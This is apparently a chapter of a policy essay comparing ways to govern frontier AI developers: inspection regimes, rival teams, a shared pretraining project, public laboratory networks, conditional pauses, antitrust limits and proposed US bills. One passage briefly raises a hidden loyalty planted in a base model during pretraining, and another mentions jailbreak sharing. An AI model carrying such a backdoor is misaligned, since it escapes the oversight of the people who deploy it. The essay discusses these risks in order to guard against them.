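Many critics of a CERN for AI share Sam Altman's preference for an agency that inspects developers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They argue that a new public laboratory would probably trail the companies and do little for safety, and that a laboratory that replaced the companies would first need a worldwide ban on training AI anywhere else. Agreeing on and enforcing that ban would be the hard part, and governments would need inspectors to enforce it. If they succeeded, they could use the same inspectors to make several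 developers meet safety standards, without running a laboratory.

In Belfield's sketch of such an agency, countries would regulate their own developers, and the agency would check that their rules and enforcement were good enough. It would also help countries share the benefits of AI. A separate treaty would allow only countries that passed these checks to import advanced chips. This treaty might be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear goods in one respect, because many steps in chipmaking depend on just one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

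Inspecting several developers would still allow comparisons between them and leave their staff with other places to work. It could also make the race less dangerous, because inspectors would enforce a minimum level of safety. That would help with any number of developers, as long as every serious competitor was inspected.

The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium, but nobody can yet measure as confidently how dangerous a model is. The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Even nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Hausenloy and colleagues would add that inspectors who arrive after training may be too late, so an agency would need to check plans and monitor data centres during training.

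A treaty would also need a way to relax its limits once AI became safer. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specified when its purpose would be complete. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time, so the remaining members would have a chance to respond before a competitor overtook them.

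Belfield thinks an international system could take years or decades to build, but would grow out of existing arrangements, such as national rules for frontier models and the network of government AI safety institutes. Inspectors would need to watch only about five to ten frontier companies. They could begin with the American ones, whose government already has a voluntary scheme for seeing models before release. But inspections would not address the race with China until they also covered developers there.

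## Can the benefits of several developers be kept without the race?

An inspectorate would supervise the rival developers as they are, while other designs would change how they compete. Some put competing teams inside one project, some let companies compete over only part of the work, and some ask separate companies to coordinate on safety. They all try to keep the comparison, second opinions and alternative jobs that rivals provide, without the pressure to cut precautions.

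### Two weapons laboratories with one owner

Until 1952 Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller, who had worked there, thought it was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly and campaigned for a second laboratory with Ernest Lawrence's support. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, objected that a second laboratory would draw talent away from Los Alamos. The Air Force and influential members of Congress sided with Teller, and Livermore opened in California that September.

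The US government set up the Livermore weapons laboratory as a rival to Los Alamos mainly to speed up the work. Livermore's first two test devices fizzled in 1953, but by 1960 it had designed a warhead light enough for the Polaris submarine missile. So two teams with one owner can still race. If a single AI project gave its next budget to whichever team finished first, it would recreate the race it was meant to prevent.

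The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how the two laboratories that design US nuclear warheads check each other. During the Cold War they competed on designs, and nuclear tests showed whether the designs worked. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, they had to rely much more on computer simulations and on each other's criticism.

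Since 2008, the director of each laboratory has been able to ask a team at the other to assess the weapons the director is responsible for. The team uses its own computer model of the weapon and reports directly to that director, who uses the findings in an annual assessment of the arsenal. Funding doesn't depend on the result. Several current and former directors thought the process worked because neither laboratory won or lost.

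It also works because the laboratories have separate simulation codes and have modelled plutonium in fundamentally different ways. Both trust their results more when the results agree, and look for the reason when they don't. They resolved some long-standing differences about plutonium this way.

Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, has no American counterpart. A British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety system that Sandia's own reviewers had missed. That is only one case, but it suggests that a single AI project without rival teams could still gain a good deal from outside reviewers.

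Reviews went less smoothly when a contract was at stake. The two laboratories once competed to design a replacement warhead, and each criticised the other's design in front of the officials who would choose the winner. Both designs improved, but the laboratories were left resentful and distrustful of the agency in charge. Congress then cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype. AI developers may also accept private criticism from a rival more readily than public criticism, but overseers learn nothing from a private review unless someone is required to show it to them.

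### Two detectors at CERN

CERN has used rival teams to check a scientific claim. Its Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together, and two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record the debris at different points on the ring. About 3,000 scientists worked on each. The two teams chose different magnets and different instruments for measuring energy, so a fault in one design would probably not appear in the other. They also analysed their data separately and kept their results from each other until they were ready.

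In December 2011, both groups saw weak signs of a new particle roughly 130 times as heavy as a proton. On July 4, 2012, both announced signals of about five standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics. If the particle did not exist, chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million attempts. Because a second detector found the same signal, faulty equipment or a mistaken analysis was also an unlikely explanation. The groups could still have shared an error, since they used the same proton beams and much of the same theory.

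Agreement between the two groups can also mislead. In December 2015 both saw hints of another, much heavier particle, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The hints disappeared when the detectors collected more data in 2016. Evidence may still be weak when two teams find it independently, which matters for AI tests that look for rare behaviour.

### Do teams with one paymaster stay independent?

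The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had the same owner and, until 2006, the same manager, the University of California. They still remained rivals for more than half a century, so sharing an owner doesn't automatically end independence. Each had its own director, staff, site and methods, as well as local politicians who wanted it to survive.

Their independence can still erode. The National Academies reported concerns that staff were moving between the two laboratories and that officials were encouraging them to share codes. Thorough checks are also tempting to cut back. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams reassessed a submarine warhead from scratch, but the government later replaced this method with smaller, less formal reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

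ATLAS and CMS have more protection because much of their funding comes from outside CERN. Universities and research institutes in dozens of countries employ most of the scientists, and national funding agencies paid for most of the equipment. CERN's director could not dismiss a physicist in Chicago for reaching an inconvenient result. To get the same independence, an AI project could let universities or member states employ some of its researchers.

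Duplicating work would set an AI project back substantially. Suppose a project divides its chips equally between two teams, and each year better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Each team would be about a year behind a single team with all the chips. That is longer than the current American lead over China, so a government that wanted to win the race would be tempted to merge the teams. But if the project had pooled the chips of four equal companies, each team would still have twice as many as any one company had.

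If a single project had two rival teams, its overseers could compare them, and the teams could catch some of each other's mistakes. A dissenter could perhaps move from one team to the other, but not after losing a security clearance. Neither team could refuse the government as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so having rival teams would do little to limit the concentration of power.

### One base model and many sellers

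Another proposal is to divide AI development by stage. A "Pre-Training Project" would be the only Western body allowed to increase the computing power used for pretraining. It would test the resulting models for catastrophic risks and build AI agents to help with its own research. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five companies would then refine the base models, turn them into products and sell them.

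The companies would compete over prices and products but not over who could train the largest model. The project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or spend profits on political lobbying, because it would have no business of its own. Electricity markets work somewhat like this where one regulated company runs the grid and many others sell power over it. A regulator would similarly have to make the project offer every company the same models at the same time on fair terms.

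The split made more sense when pretraining accounted for most of a model's ability. Later training now matters a great deal too, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. Companies that received the same base model could therefore still race to make it more capable, perhaps by cutting precautions. If the project also took over large-scale later training, the companies would have little to do except design products.

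Model security poses another difficulty. If the project gave its weights to six companies, thieves would have seven places to steal them from. If it kept the weights and let companies refine models on its computers, the weights would be easier to protect, but the project could see what all its customers were doing and could cut any of them off.

Many companies would test the same base model, so they would probably find more of its flaws than one developer would. But they would all inherit any flaw they missed, including a hidden loyalty planted during pretraining. Staff who refined models could change employers, but those who worked on pretraining could not. The project would keep its research agents for itself, and these might be the most powerful systems anyone had. Its backers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to limit the project's power reliably.

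### Bengio's network of public laboratories

In an essay for the Journal of Democracy in October 2023, Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. They would receive public money but stay independent of any one government. They would study safe AI and develop defences against dangerous AI that others might build. Bengio wanted several laboratories so that if one made a serious mistake or a would-be dictator took it over, the others could respond.

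Using several laboratories in this design makes it less likely that the defence work fails everywhere, but more likely that secrets are stolen. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of failing in its work and, separately, a 10% chance of having its secrets stolen. If the risks are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.1^5, or 0.001%, but the probability that at least one loses its secrets is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Bengio therefore wanted the laboratories to be highly secure. Sharing less would limit what each theft revealed but make it harder for the laboratories to build on each other's work.

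Bengio's proposed network of public laboratories would give dissenting staff a choice of non-commercial employers and let overseers compare the laboratories with one another. It would also need the strict regulation of companies that Bengio wanted, because otherwise the companies would keep racing and the laboratories would need enough chips to defend against models built by others.

### Sharing warnings between companies

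Companies could coordinate without creating a new laboratory. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous new capabilities. If one company discovers a new type of jailbreak, the others can block it before criminals try it on their models. The companies can still compete for customers, and employees who disagree with their employer can still move to another. But sharing warnings doesn't stop a company from releasing a model too soon.

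Some coordination is also public, such as joint warnings that inform overseers without limiting any company's products. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

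Competition law generally allows companies to share security warnings. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would go further and let AI developers coordinate their responses to security threats, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop abuses.

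### "We will pause if you do"

Agreeing to pause is harder. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. Anthropic has dropped its unconditional pledge and now makes some delays depend on its rivals. Many employees want to make pauses practical, and more than 1,300, including chief executives and chief scientists, have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

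If every company promises to pause once the others do, they can all keep developing without breaking their promises. Someone has to turn these conditional offers into a single agreement that takes effect on a set date or when a specified danger appears.

The offers also leave the terms vague. A company could stop training larger models but keep refining existing ones, or stop releasing models but keep using them for its own research. If AI is speeding up AI research, a pause that covers only releases could let the most dangerous work continue where outsiders can't see it. The companies have not settled who would check compliance or what conditions would end the pause. A satellite image can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

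A pause is more likely to begin if it requires fewer companies. Suppose each company has an independent 90% chance of agreeing. An agreement that needs the three leading developers then has a 73% chance of starting, while one that needs all nine in the AI Safety Index has a 39% chance. But a pause by the three leaders would let the other six catch up, so it might have to be short.

### Competition law and secret agreements

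A joint pause also resembles a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back better products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions may be no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to let them decide that competition itself was dangerous.

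The companies have safer ways to proceed. They can jointly ask Congress to order a pause, since the law generally protects joint lobbying. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Either way, public officials would help set the terms, which would make it harder for the companies to choose ones that mainly suited themselves.

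Officials have good reason to attend technical meetings between AI developers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust cleaning systems. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers had agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. An official who compared their cars might have concluded that the industry could do no better. AI companies could mislead their overseers in the same way if they privately agreed to disclose only certain test results or to say that a particular safeguard was impractical.

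Daimler told the European Commission about a cartel it belonged to and escaped a fine. Competition authorities often offer this leniency to give each cartel member a reason to report the others first. Legislators could offer the same leniency to AI developers that report a secret agreement to hide risks. A single project would have no rival to report it, although its employees still could.

### The cryptography discoveries

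Coordination between AI developers can be valuable but lack openness, as the best recent example shows. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

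A single project could have reported the same weaknesses, but when two companies find them separately, the government has more reason to believe that others will find them too and that it needs to act quickly.

Google also reported progress in this area, though less of it, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. The joint statement announced no pause, and the two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Withholding the methods is sensible, but without the dates outsiders can't check how quickly either company told the government.

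The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most of her argument can be judged without relying on her word.

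Her objection is strongest against a long pause. A short pause could still help if the best foreign models are some months behind, because organisations would have more time to replace vulnerable systems. It would also leave spies less to steal. Neither benefit would last if a rival made the same discovery and kept it secret.

VandeHei reported that the National Security Agency also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Outsiders can't see the officials' reasons, as in the Fable 5 affair.

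### A public regulator for several companies

Congress could replace this private arrangement with a public one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

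| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, including for models used internally |
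| Limits on the pace of AI | None specified | None specified | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses the race most directly. It would let the regulator require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, which is in effect a power to ban fully automated research. The Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which rivals can't test. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, so courts could hold a company responsible even if officials were too friendly with it.

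The race model gives a rough idea of what a minimum standard could do. In the earlier example, five teams that did not know any team's capability each chose a safety level of 0.4, with a 60% chance of disaster. If a regulator enforces a minimum of 0.8, all five do exactly the minimum and the risk falls to 20%.

Now suppose one team, perhaps a foreign one, is outside the regulator's reach. It does best by choosing a safety level of 0.7, which gives it a 30% chance of winning. The overall risk is then

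0.3 × (1 − 0.7) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.23

or 23%. The outsider is more careful than it was before, because losing to a careful rival is less bad than losing to a reckless one. If it is so hostile that it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, it chooses 0.5, wins about half the time, and the risk rises to 35%. In this model, then, domestic rules help even when one competitor ignores them. But the model gives the outsider no head start, and real regulators can't measure safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

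An independent testing organisation that developers choose and pay may hesitate to fail a customer. Government evaluators who work inside a company may come to see problems as its managers do. To prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can be stationed at one power plant. An AI regulator could rotate its evaluators between developers, which would also help them learn which precautions are possible.

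Companies will also try to influence the rules. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act at the time. Having several developers helps a little, because legislators can ask a rival whether a stricter rule would be unworkable. It helps less if the whole industry wants a weaker rule.

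The government's treatment of Anthropic makes misuse of the power to block models a serious concern. Congress could require officials to publish their reasons for blocking a model, except for genuine secrets, and let developers challenge the decision quickly in court.

The SAFE AI Act's largest practical problem is delay. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. Meanwhile, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Commerce Department's AI centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors. A regulator would need that information to set a sensible speed limit on AI development.

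### How the designs compare

The designs preserve different benefits and leave different costs:

| Design | Comparison and error-catching | Other jobs for dissenters | Race pressure | Security | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival teams in one project | Good, if the teams use different methods and overseers see both | Few | Lower at home, unless the owner rewards speed | Fewer organisations to protect | High |
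| Pre-Training Project | Good for products, weak for pretraining | Only outside pretraining | Lower in pretraining, but not in later training | Worse if companies hold the weights | High in the project, lower among sellers |
| Bengio's network | Good | Several | Low between laboratories, unchanged between companies | More sites to protect | Low, if no government controls the network |
| Companies that share warnings | Good, unless they also agree on what to hide | Several | Unchanged | Slightly better | Spread among companies |
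| Joint pause | More time for tests, but hard to verify | Several | Lower while it lasts | More time to improve defences | Spread among companies |
| Regulator over several companies | Best, if officials can see inside each one | Several | Lower at home | Better if the rules cover it | The government gains a veto |

Some of these designs would work better together. A regulator could define what counts as a pause, check that companies kept to it and, if Congress gave it the authority, protect them from antitrust claims. It could also have rival developers test each other's unreleased models and send the results to officials and to the company concerned. This would resemble how Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's weapons, except that the companies would have different owners and could still take the regulator to court.
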